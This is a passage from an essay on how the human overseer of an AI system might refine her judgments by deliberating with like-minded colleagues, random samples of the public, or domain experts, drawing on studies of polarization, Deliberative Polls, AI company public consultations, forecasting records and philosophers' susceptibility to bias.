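The other experiment used only like-minded groups and varied the rules of discussion. Lindell and colleagues surveyed Finnish speakers about the status of Swedish, the country's second national language, which Finnish-speaking pupils have to study at school. They again scored people from 0 to 14, with higher scores meaning more favourable to Swedish, and again left out those in the middle. Their analysis covers 187 people, who talked for two hours in person or by video. Everyone received the same neutral information.

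About half of the participants had a moderator who enforced five rules. Everyone should be able to take part equally. There are no right or wrong opinions, and nobody has the final truth. People should try to give reasons for their views. They should treat each other with respect and be open to other opinions, including those held outside the group. They should try to put themselves in other people's position. In the remaining groups, the moderator only watched.

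Without rules, opponents of Swedish became more opposed by 0.25 points, and supporters became more supportive by 0.37. With rules, opponents became more favourable by 0.32 and supporters hardly changed. Across both sides, views became more extreme by 0.31 without rules and less extreme by 0.16 with them. For example, opponents who talked freely became more doubtful that having two languages benefits the economy, while those who followed the rules became less doubtful.

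These effects are small. Having rules made a difference of 0.47 points on a 14-point scale, and the researchers counted results as significant at the 10% level, which is more lenient than the usual 5%. The free discussions widened the gap between the two sides by about 4% of the length of the scale, compared with about 18% in Colorado, where the instruction to seek consensus may have added to the pressure. Lindell and colleagues warn that real enclaves, which form over a long time, may be harder to shift than groups assembled for an afternoon.

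The experiment also doesn't show which part of the package worked. It might have been the moderator, the requirement to give reasons or the reminder that other people disagree. The rule that no opinion is right or wrong could have made people more moderate just by making strong views seem impolite. That would be a poor reason for the overseer to move from 8 to 6, even though it would look like success in a study of polarization.

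Together, the experiments suggest that good rules can stop a like-minded group from becoming more extreme, but can't replace all the effects of a mixed group. In the immigration experiment, participants with restrictive views had a moderator and rules in both kinds of group, yet their views moved nearly three times as far in mixed groups as in like-minded ones. The overseer's colleagues can follow every rule and still miss an argument that an outsider would have raised early on.

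### When a stronger view is a better one

In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) argue against automatically treating polarization as a fault. They went back to the immigration experiment and compared the people who became more extreme with those who became more moderate. The two kinds of people had similar social backgrounds, abilities and emotional profiles. Both had learned during the discussion and showed fairly high empathy, and group pressure had barely affected either.

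Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, adds an explanation from the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson, who think discussion can help people understand what they really want. Someone may begin near the middle because she hasn't worked out her view. Suppose the overseer chose 6 because both sides seemed to have a point. If a colleague helps her see that her objection is to the AI taking part in the deception, she might move to 8, which could reflect her view better than 6 did.

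According to Lindell, theorists broadly agree that a defensible change of opinion should reflect good reasoning and information, freedom from group pressure, or ethical qualities such as empathy. These conditions also apply when an opinion becomes more moderate. An overseer who drops from 8 to 6 because her colleagues looked uncomfortable has no better reason for changing her opinion than one who rises from 6 to 8 to impress them.

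Like-minded company makes it harder for the overseer to tell whether her view shifted for a good reason. If one argument shifted it, she can examine that argument, but her colleagues were the people least likely to look for a serious weakness in it. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues also found that having few immigrants in some of the groups was associated with polarization against immigration, which suggests that empathy for people who aren't present is limited.

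Some researchers argue in favor of enclaves. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues cite the political scientist Diana Mutz, who argues that talking with like-minded people builds the enthusiasm that gets people involved in politics. They also cite Christopher Karpowitz and colleagues, who think marginalized groups should first deliberate among themselves, so that more powerful people can't dominate them, and then join the wider public discussion. Neither argument gives an overseer much reason to join an enclave. She doesn't need more enthusiasm, and she is the powerful one because the AI will do what she approves of. But deliberating in that order still makes sense for her, since her peers can help her put her view into words before she takes it to people who don't share it.

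### Drift over longer periods

The experiments lasted a few hours. A different problem could arise if a model predicts what the overseer would think after decades with the same few colleagues. Wei Dai raised this problem in an exchange with Christiano about whether people could deliberate separately from their competition for power and resources.

Christiano hopes that AI systems could compete on people's behalf, giving them time and safety to work out what they want. Dai replied that deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. On this view, many of today's standards for good thinking came from the European Enlightenment and spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in living standards. Without such pressure, a society's standards could decay or drift, and nobody knows how to prevent that.

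Dai suggested that this could happen because people hold beliefs partly to show what kind of person they are. Standards of reasoning could then change as clothing fashions do, without getting better or worse. In the past, groups that happened to find good standards gained influence and spread them. A community that has no rivals and faces no consequences loses that correction. New technology can also unintentionally upset good habits, and Dai thought that cable news and social media already had.

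Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check on people's thinking and that losing it is scary, but he saw little evidence that the lasting decline Dai feared would be widespread. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, since nobody can see the far future, but he pointed to what he regarded as severe decline already under way. For example, he knew people who were certain that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen, and he could not talk them out of it.

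Dai thought that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than 50% of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought that competition might halve the easy losses but would do little to reduce most of the hard ones. These guesses cover every way that people might deliberate badly, including manipulation, so they don't measure the danger of one closed circle of colleagues.

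Much of the disagreement is about whether people eventually recover from bad ideas. Dai asked what would make them "snap out of" an idea they had been talked into. Christiano thinks most of the easy losses come from people locking in a poor view before they have had a chance to recover, so he would consider restricting some kinds of binding commitment.

The same distinction matters for the overseer. If the AI consults her judgment afresh every year, a year of bad influence from her colleagues does limited damage, because she can meet other people and change her mind. If it predicts the result of one long reflection and acts on it permanently, nobody can correct the drift. Dai's evidence for drift is mostly anecdotal, but in the second case the overseer would need strong evidence against it before deliberating only with people who think as she does. Regular contact with outsiders would be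 a simple precaution, although Dai would presumably say that the outsiders' standards could drift too.

### When the overseer works at an AI company

The overseer of an advanced AI might well work for the company that makes it, and her most obvious peers would be her coworkers. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) show in *The AI expectations gap* how unusual such people can be. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees of the AI company Anthropic mostly the same questions.

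The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff were also more likely to say that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less (59%, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work).

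Suppose the overseer invites four coworkers at random. If the 91% figure holds for them, there is a 69% chance that all four expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. With four random US adults, the chance would be about 2%. So even if nobody planned it, she could easily spend a week discussing AI without meeting anyone who doubts that it will soon be highly capable.

This matters for the car question because her answer depends on how often the AI will be right. Coworkers who expect fast progress may tell her not to worry much about false accusations, since the next model will make fewer of them. Their optimism could come from better information, since they use the technology more intensively than most people and some of them build it. It could also come from selection, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply to AI companies. The survey can't separate these explanations.

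Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff and the public seem to reason alike about unemployment but start from different expectations. If the same is true of the car question, the overseer and an ordinary buyer could settle part of their disagreement by looking at evidence about the AI's accuracy. But the survey covered technology and jobs, not how bad it is to accuse an innocent seller, so the overseer can't learn from it whether her coworkers' values are as unusual as their forecasts.

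Even if the coworkers' values were entirely ordinary, asking only them would do little for legitimacy. The man selling his car and the person thinking of buying it would have to live with a rule that a company's employees had worked out among themselves. Good forecasts might persuade them that the AI is accurate, but not that those employees should decide how much a user's confidence is worth.

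## A random sample of the public

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on friends or coworkers could choose her co-deliberators by lottery. Ancient Athens filled some offices this way, and Grönlund and Setälä note that the political scientist Robert Dahl called for a randomly selected body of citizens in 1970. The modern version is the mini-public, a randomly selected group of citizens who deliberate after a briefing. For the car question, the organizers might invite 150 adults, explain the arguments on both sides, and ask when an AI should expose its user.

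### What the sample represents

In a simple random sample, everyone in the population has the same chance of selection. Organizers usually stratify the sample by dividing the population into groups by traits such as age and region, then filling a set share of the places from each group. Spotlight PA (2025) reports that the organizers of a 2025 event in Pennsylvania matched the sample to the state's regions and its mix of ages, races, education and political leanings. They also paid people to attend, which makes it easier to accept for those who can't afford to give up a weekend without pay.

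*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares several forms of mini-public. A citizens' jury has up to two dozen members, who try to agree on recommendations. A citizens' assembly is larger (about 160 people in British Columbia) and meets over several weekends. A Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin began developing in the late 1980s, often gathers several hundred people. Participants don't have to agree on anything, and they fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the discussions.

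The first questionnaire estimates what the public thinks now. The second is supposed to estimate what the public would think if everybody had the same briefing and discussions. If an overseer wants to know whether sellers would stop confiding in an AI that might expose them, people's first reactions are the better guide, because real users won't have spent a weekend on the subject. If she wants to know whether the AI should expose them, she has more reason to listen to people who have heard both sides.

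### Whom the lottery misses

If a share p of the population holds some view, the chance that a random group of n people includes nobody who holds it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| People drawn | Chance of missing a 10% minority | Chance of missing a 1% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 12 | 28% | 89% |
| 150 | almost zero | 22% |
| 523 | almost zero | 0.5% |

The organizers need 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a 10% minority, and 299 people for a 1% minority. Stratification can guarantee places for a minority, but only if the organizers think of it and can identify its members. They can easily reserve places for people under 30, but are less likely to think of reserving one for somebody whose brakes failed after a seller hid a repair report.

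A larger sample doesn't help people who aren't on the list it is drawn from. Fishkin and colleagues drew only on registered voters for a national event where participants discussed undocumented immigrants, so no undocumented immigrant could take part, though some participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and could speak about them. Participants in large samples also split into smaller groups to talk. If 523 people form 40 groups, a 1% minority has about five members among them, and at least 35 groups include none.

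Luck affects the average too. Suppose the public averages 5 on the car question, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the overseer starts at 6 and gives her co-deliberators a weight of 0.4. The public's true average would take her to 5.6 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5), which still leans towards telling, because the midpoint of the 1-to-10 scale is 5.5. She would end up below the midpoint if her co-deliberators averaged less than 4.75. With four random people, this happens about 42% of the time, so the draw replaces her own preferences about co-deliberators with something close to a coin toss. With 150 people, it happens about 11% of the time.

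A small random sample can even produce an enclave by accident. If 80% of the public favours telling, there is a 41% chance that four randomly chosen companions all favour it.

### America in One Room

The best-known Deliberative Poll, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin and colleagues gathered 526 registered voters for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered the questionnaires but didn't meet.

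The participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The briefing gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each one, and experts with opposing views checked it. Participants talked in groups of about 13, with moderators trained not to reveal their own opinions. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views. At the end, each participant privately rated every proposal from 0 to 10, and there was no vote by show of hands.

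The two parties had started far apart on 26 of the proposals, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. Their averages moved closer on 22 of these. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government-funded savings bond for every newborn, fell from 62% to 21%. Members of each party also rated the other party 13 or 14 points warmer afterwards on a "feeling thermometer".

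People who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Someone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards, so this is less impressive than it sounds. But the control group had the same constraint, and the deliberators still moved significantly more.

Some of the changes look like learning. In *Can deliberation save democracy?*, Bzdek relates Fishkin's account of the immigration result. Many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, and in the discussions they encountered evidence that these immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. An overseer who changed her view for this kind of reason could still reasonably call the new view her own.

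However, a group can polarize even as the gap between its parties shrinks. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) combined the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average moved from 4.14, slightly on the liberal side, to 3.87, and on immigration it moved from 4.34 to 3.17. In four of the five subject areas, the average moved further in the direction it already leaned. Only on the economy did it move back towards the middle. Better arguments could explain the overall shift, and private ratings make social pressure less likely, but the overseer shouldn't assume that a random sample will leave her near the centre.

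Later events have also had mixed results. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) covers a weekend in June 2025 with 175 Pennsylvania voters and a control group of 502. Support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 30% to 69% among Democrats and from 42% to 72% among Republicans, which nearly closed the gap. Both parties also became more supportive of visas for low-skilled workers, but Democrats moved more, so the gap grew from 32 points to 40. Support for rural hospital grants fell from 83% to 72% among Republicans and rose from 89% to 97% among Democrats, widening the gap from 6 points to 25. The figures for each party are rough because the sample is small.

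*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses two much larger online polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta, one with 6,342 participants and the other with 1,529. In the control groups, opinions consistently drew closer together when people answered the same survey twice. Among the deliberators, opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others. The paper also cites a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization, of which roughly half reported that polarization increased and half that it decreased.

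Their own contribution was to check whether people's answers stayed in the same order relative to one another. If the overseer starts at 6 and a neighbour at 8, and both move a point lower, she is still below him. If she rises to 8 while he falls to 5, they have swapped order. On 97% of questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, deliberation changed the order more than simply repeating the survey did. This suggests that many people were reconsidering for themselves, since people who all moved together would have stayed in order.

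### How long the changes lasted

Ten months after the Dallas weekend, the participants' average score had moved back from 3.87 to 4.05, close to where it began. Their policy views seem to show no lasting effect when compared with the control group's.

A year after the weekend, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The two groups had differed from the start, so the weekend did not necessarily cause this gap. Participants had more education and were already 0.33 points more liberal than the control group, a larger difference than the 0.27 points they moved over the weekend. After adjusting for initial characteristics, Fishkin and colleagues estimated that the weekend's changes in policy views raised the likelihood of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points. They also found that participants followed the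 campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing.

Changes in opinion lasted better after an online event about elections. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform, support for letting people with felony convictions vote after prison rose from 50% to 65%, and was still at 58% three months later. But three months is much less than ten, and the follow-up gives figures only for policies on which the change in opinion remained significant.

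After a public consultation, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine the consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh.

Fading is a bigger problem for an overseer. Suppose she moves from 6 to 5 during a weekend with the public, then returns to her coworkers and is back at 6 by the following summer. An AI that is supposed to follow her considered judgment has to know which number to use. If she has forgotten the argument that moved her, someone can remind her of it. If she remembers it and no longer finds it convincing, the 6 better reflects her considered judgment.

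### What the lottery itself contributed

Unlike the control group, the participants in Dallas had mixed company, a balanced briefing, trained moderators, access to experts and a weekend with little else to do. The comparison measures the combined effect of these differences, so it can't show that random selection reduced the distance between the parties.

Fishkin and colleagues' explanation relies heavily on procedure. The briefing and the moderators keep the arguments balanced, and confidential questionnaires weaken the pressure to conform. They also report that when earlier Deliberative Polls gave some people only the information, those people's opinions changed little or not at all. So the discussion seems to matter, but a dozen carefully chosen Republicans and Democrats might have done as well under the same rules as a group drawn by lottery. The Finnish experiments on enclaves varied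 membership separately, but they compared like-minded groups with evenly balanced ones, and neither kind was a random sample. A direct test would be to hold the same weekend for a random sample, a hand-picked mixture and a group of volunteers.

Even in a large sample, much depends on who is in a participant's small group. Goyal and colleagues studied 116 groups at an event for American colleges and used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from the discussions. Members of groups that voiced more support for a proposal tended to move further towards it, though the pattern was a little weaker for members who hadn't spoken on the subject. The link was stronger when speakers justified their positions with examples and anecdotes, but new information had no comparable effect. These are correlations, and people may voice support because they are already changing their minds. Still, an overseer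 who joins a sample of 500 will spend most of her time with about a dozen people, and will hear mainly from the talkative ones.

### Equal chances and blind deference

A lottery has a stronger claim to legitimacy. Everyone who must live with a rule has a claim to help make it, but there are too many of them to deliberate together. Giving them all the same chance of a place treats them as equals, and it prevents the overseer and her employer from filling the group with allies.

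In a country of 200 million adults, however, each person's chance of being drawn for one of 150 places is only about one in 1.3 million. Those drawn are only invited, and the people who accept may differ from those who refuse. Participants may not get an equal hearing either. *Political Deliberation* (Myers and Mendelberg, 2013) describes research in which the bias against women's participation and influence was much smaller when women were a large majority in a group that decided by majority vote, or a small minority in one that had to be unanimous.

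The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that mini-publics require everybody else to defer blindly. Outsiders didn't choose the members, can't vote them out and didn't hear the discussions that changed their minds. Successful deliberation makes this worse. It has to change the members' opinions, or an ordinary survey would have been enough, but members who change their minds no longer think like the people they are supposed to represent. For example, a Democrat who stayed at home and liked baby bonds at first agreed with 62% of the Democrats who went to Dallas, but by Sunday she agreed with only 21% of them.

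*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (2025) offers three replies. One is that the sample shows what the whole public, including the outsiders, would think under good conditions. But somebody has to decide which conditions are good, just as somebody has to decide which idealized version of an overseer counts. And telling the Democrat at home that she would have changed her mind doesn't give her a reason to change it.

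Another reply is to publicize the members' reasons so that outsiders can judge the arguments themselves instead of deferring blindly. But the paper concedes that mere exposure to the arguments may have little effect on highly polarized issues and can sometimes backfire.

The most ambitious reply is to let far more people deliberate. In 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate policy online in 104 small groups. Software ran the meetings, giving people 45-second turns and prompting those who stayed silent. In principle, it could run any number of groups. If everyone took part, no sample would be needed and there would be no outsiders to object.

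Lafont's objection still applies when an AI's overseer deliberates with a random sample, because the man selling his car doesn't hear the discussion. But he already has to live with the judgment of an overseer he didn't choose. The sample's members needn't have any connection with the company, and he could have been one of them, so he has somewhat more reason to accept their judgment than hers alone.

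### Advising the overseer or outvoting her

A random sample will tend to pull the overseer towards the public's average view. If the AI is supposed to follow her judgment, this makes it less faithful to that judgment, unless the public gives her good reasons to change her mind. The pull is useful if she is only standing in for the public, because her original view may just reflect her unusual job or upbringing.

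Suppose the overseer favours 6 and 12 random citizens average 5. If all 13 share the decision by averaging, the result is 5.08. That is below the midpoint of 5.5, so the AI leans towards keeping the seller's secret although she still thinks it should tell. With 150 citizens, the result is 5.01 and her view has less than 1% of the weight. Voting wouldn't help her much. If each citizen is equally likely to vote either way, her vote breaks a tie 23% of the time with 12 citizens and 6.5% of the time with 150. Letting the sample share the decision makes sense if the AI is meant to follow the public, but then it is odd to call her the overseer.

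If the 12 citizens only advise her, she can ask what explains their average. It might be 5 because everyone is unsure, or because half say 2 and half say 8. In the second case, nobody holds the opinion 5 represents, so she would do better to ask both halves for their reasons than to move toward it.

She can also use what the citizens say as evidence. Many of them have bought or sold a car, and they know something about what they would confide to a machine, though they probably don't know how often the AI mistakes an honest seller for a cheat. If 9 of the 12 say they would stop using an AI that might report them, that is evidence that reporting would drive users away, even if she disagrees with them about whether it would be right. Their actual behaviour would be stronger evidence, since people don't always do what they predict.

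She could hear the arguments before she learns how many people are on each side, so that she doesn't follow the majority just because it is the majority. A Deliberative Poll works a little like this, because participants don't announce their final ratings to one another.

### How AI developers have asked the public

AI companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave, though usually with less discussion than a mini-public involves. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged possible replies to sensitive prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. The group was varied, but OpenAI didn't present it as a random sample of the world's population.

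Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four replies to each and explaining their ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. On average, people agreed with the AI's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

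The 80% may overstate how well the document itself matches public opinion. OpenAI points out that the model doing the ranking had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Its rankings might have matched people's partly because of that training.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and an AI model checked them against the reasons people had given. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, including that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

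OpenAI then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The participants therefore had an advisory role. They influenced the document that guides the models but didn't see the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledged that it might have misinterpreted their views and that a heavily automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists this kind of exercise among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

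Two earlier exercises, both held in 2023, took different approaches. The smaller of the Meta polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed was about generative AI, and its participants received balanced briefings and could question experts. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules that had broad support. This gave the public more direct influence on a model's training, but people voted on short statements without discussing them.

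OpenAI's method would be easy to apply to the car question. People could read about the hidden repair report and rank four replies, from silently drafting the seller's message to warning the buyer. The overseer would learn which reply people prefer at first sight, but not which they would prefer after hearing how often the AI is wrong or how easily a rival could plant a false report.

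## Domain experts

A random sample of the public can tell the overseer what people think of an AI that exposes its users, but hardly anyone in the sample will know how often such an AI accuses an honest seller. For that, she may want to ask an expert. But experts have very different kinds of knowledge, and only some of them can prove that they have it.

### What an expert can prove

Fraud investigators are experts on facts. An investigator who thinks a seller's messages are deceptive may later learn from a confession or a court case whether he was right, and after a few hundred cases he has a track record. The same is true of people who test the accuracy of AI systems.

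Moral philosophers are experts on argument. A philosopher might notice that the overseer would want a human assistant to warn the buyer, and ask her why an AI should be different. The question is useful, but no later event will show whether the two cases are alike. In *On the Limitations and Criticism of Experimental Philosophy*, Bach contrasts philosophy with finance and medicine in this respect. Researchers can count how often professionals in those fields were right, because a market rises or falls and a patient recovers or doesn't, but philosophers have no comparable way to check a theory of free will.

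Other people are experts on the overseer's own practice, which is turning judgments into ratings that an AI can follow. As Christiano's bridge example showed, the details of the ratings can change what the AI does. Someone who has worked with such ratings for years could warn the overseer that her rating of 6 will make the AI tell in cases where she wouldn't want it to. She can test his expertise quickly by asking him to predict what the AI will do and then running a thousand simulated car sales. The simulations show whether the AI acts as she intended, but they don't test whether her judgment was right.

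A track record is better evidence of expertise than a credential. Bach reports that in many fields, credentialed experts often do no better than novices or statistical models.

### How much an expert's vote should count

Suppose several people vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a seller is hiding a fault. Each is right with a known probability p, whichever answer is true, and their mistakes are independent. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule gives each voter a weight of log(p / (1 − p)) and picks the side with the larger total.

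The rule comes from multiplying odds. An expert who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. For a layperson who is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5. If the expert says yes and five laypeople say no, the odds are 9 to 1.5⁵, or about 9 to 7.6, so the expert has a 54% chance of being right. If a sixth layperson also says no, the odds become 9 to 11.4 and the expert's chance drops to 44%.

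Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 2.20 and each layperson's is 0.41. Five laypeople have a total weight of only 2.03, so it takes six, with 2.43, to outvote the expert. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote should count for the other side.

The overseer can give herself a weight too. If she is right about sellers 70% of the time, her weight is 0.85, so she should believe the expert when they disagree. The result is still her own, because she wants to know whether the seller is lying and doesn't mind who works it out.

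The rule would not fit a vote on how bad a false accusation is. It assumes that there is a right answer, that each voter's accuracy is known, and that the voters err independently. If the answer depends on the overseer's own values, a philosopher has no accuracy on the question for her to look up. If the answer is a moral truth that holds for everyone, he does have an accuracy, but nobody can measure it because nobody can check which of his answers are right.

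She could guess the philosopher's accuracy, but the outcome would then depend on her guess. If she guesses 0.9, it takes six laypeople to outvote him. At 0.7 it takes three, and at 0.5 it takes one.

Independence can fail on factual questions as well. If all six laypeople rely on the same newspaper article, together they deserve roughly the weight of one layperson, and the expert's chance of being right goes back up to 86%. The overseer can look for shared errors on factual questions by checking whether people tend to be wrong about the same cases. She can't do this on value questions, so when five philosophers agree, she won't know whether they reached their view independently or learned it from the same teacher.

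### Forecasts about AI

The overseer's rule may outlast the present model, so she needs to know how accurate later models will be. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

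Some of the experts' forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd points out that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

A 2022 tournament allows a closer comparison, because its 169 experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions now have known outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Experts had thought this 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

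Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI was the field where it happened.

In the tournament, the median of the group's forecasts was also much more accurate than a typical individual's, so the overseer should ask several experts instead of looking for the best one. People who did well on the short-run questions did not share a particular view of the long-run risks to humanity. A good record on one kind of question may be weak evidence of accuracy on another, even when both are factual.

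Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers similar evidence from a survey of 421 AI enthusiasts who volunteered predictions, most of them early in their careers in AI. Unlike the forecasters in Todd's review, they were close on most of the tests of AI ability. For example, they expected a best score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were much worse at predicting how people would respond. They expected AI companies to have $16 billion in annualized revenue, about half the true figure, and they thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. An overseer could reasonably trust such people to predict how well the next model will read a repair report, but not whether users will stop confiding in it.

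How she consults experts also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of experts suffer from framing effects, anchoring on an initial figure, and selection bias. It also describes the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others. But only the first-round estimates are independent, so she should keep them.

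For some forecasts she may not need a human expert. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points, as one would expect if many weak forecasters have as much say as the strong ones. The overseer could choose an AI forecaster by its record, as she would an investigator, but she shouldn't ask the AI she is overseeing to estimate its own reliability.

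### Whether philosophers judge cases more reliably

Philosophers often test a moral theory against their reactions to invented cases. Experiments have found that ordinary people's reactions vary with irrelevant details, and some philosophers reply that their own are steadier because of their training, an argument known as the expertise defense. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that this defense has to show both that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they are less open to irrelevant influences.

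Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether the order of cases affects philosophers' moral judgments less than other people's. In one case, a person can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the person can save the five by pushing someone in front of it. Participants were more likely to judge the two actions equally good or bad if they read about the pushing first. Across several types of case, order affected professional philosophers about as much as it did other academics and non-academics.

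The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. So a philosopher who offers the overseer a principle may hold it partly because of the order he saw the examples in.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. To encourage reflection, they made half of each group wait 15 seconds before answering. They told that half to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine how they would respond if the case were described differently.

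Besides the boxcar cases, participants read about a disease that will kill 800 people. One program is certain to save 200. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Some participants read the same programs described by how many people would die. People usually prefer the certain program when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

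The wording and the order affected philosophers at least as much as the other academics, and the delay didn't reduce these effects. Philosophers who knew these problems well, who said their opinions had been stable before the experiment, or who regarded themselves as experts on these issues were no less affected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention an earlier study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to the disease framing than college students, which suggests that expertise on facts doesn't protect against framing either.

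Later work is slightly more favorable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of bias in a large online study. Moral philosophers and laypeople were both clearly susceptible overall, but the philosophers were less biased on two of the five and about as biased on the rest. They were less affected, for example, by whether a choice was described as saving or killing, which conflicts with the earlier result. Horvath and Wiegmann consider philosophers' expertise far from settled.

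Bach offers the best defense of the philosophers. He argues that an influence on a judgment isn't necessarily a distortion. The order of cases may affect people's judgments because reading one case teaches them something about the next. Even a real bias may be too small to make someone's judgments unreliable. He adds that philosophers normally work on a case for a long time and argue about it with others, and that surveys miss much of this.

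The learning explanation is less convincing for the principles. The philosophers had all read both cases before judging the principles, so they had the same information whatever the order. Those who had taught the boxcar problem for years also seem unlikely to have learned much from reading it again. The complaint about surveys is stronger. Fifteen seconds of enforced thought is very different from a seminar, and these experiments can't show how philosophers' views would hold up after a week of objections.

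Bach also questions the common argument that philosophers lack expertise because they don't get the quick, clear feedback that seems to produce experts in other professions. He notes that the research behind this argument mostly covers people who make predictions or follow rules, whereas philosophers try to explain things and fit them together. He reports that even in fields with little feedback, experts are better than novices at spotting deeper similarities between cases and working out what explains them. Some of the evidence that Schwitzgebel and Cushman review fits this. Philosophers do unusually well on simple problems that invite a wrong intuitive answer, and in one study philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and others at evaluating arguments.

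If this is right, the overseer should value a philosopher for what he can show her and give no special weight to his first reaction. If he says that she treats a human assistant and an AI differently, for example, she can check for herself.

### Whose judgments count

In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium*, asks whose principles and judgments this method should use. Many philosophers use their own. At the other extreme, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed people about disadvantage and described the public as a partner that contributes both principles and judgments. Baderin thinks this asks too much of the public, since few people hold anything as structured as a principle. People may also reject a principle and then apply it in practice. In one study, participants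 denied that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but when they read about particular talented people, they tended to say those people deserved more.

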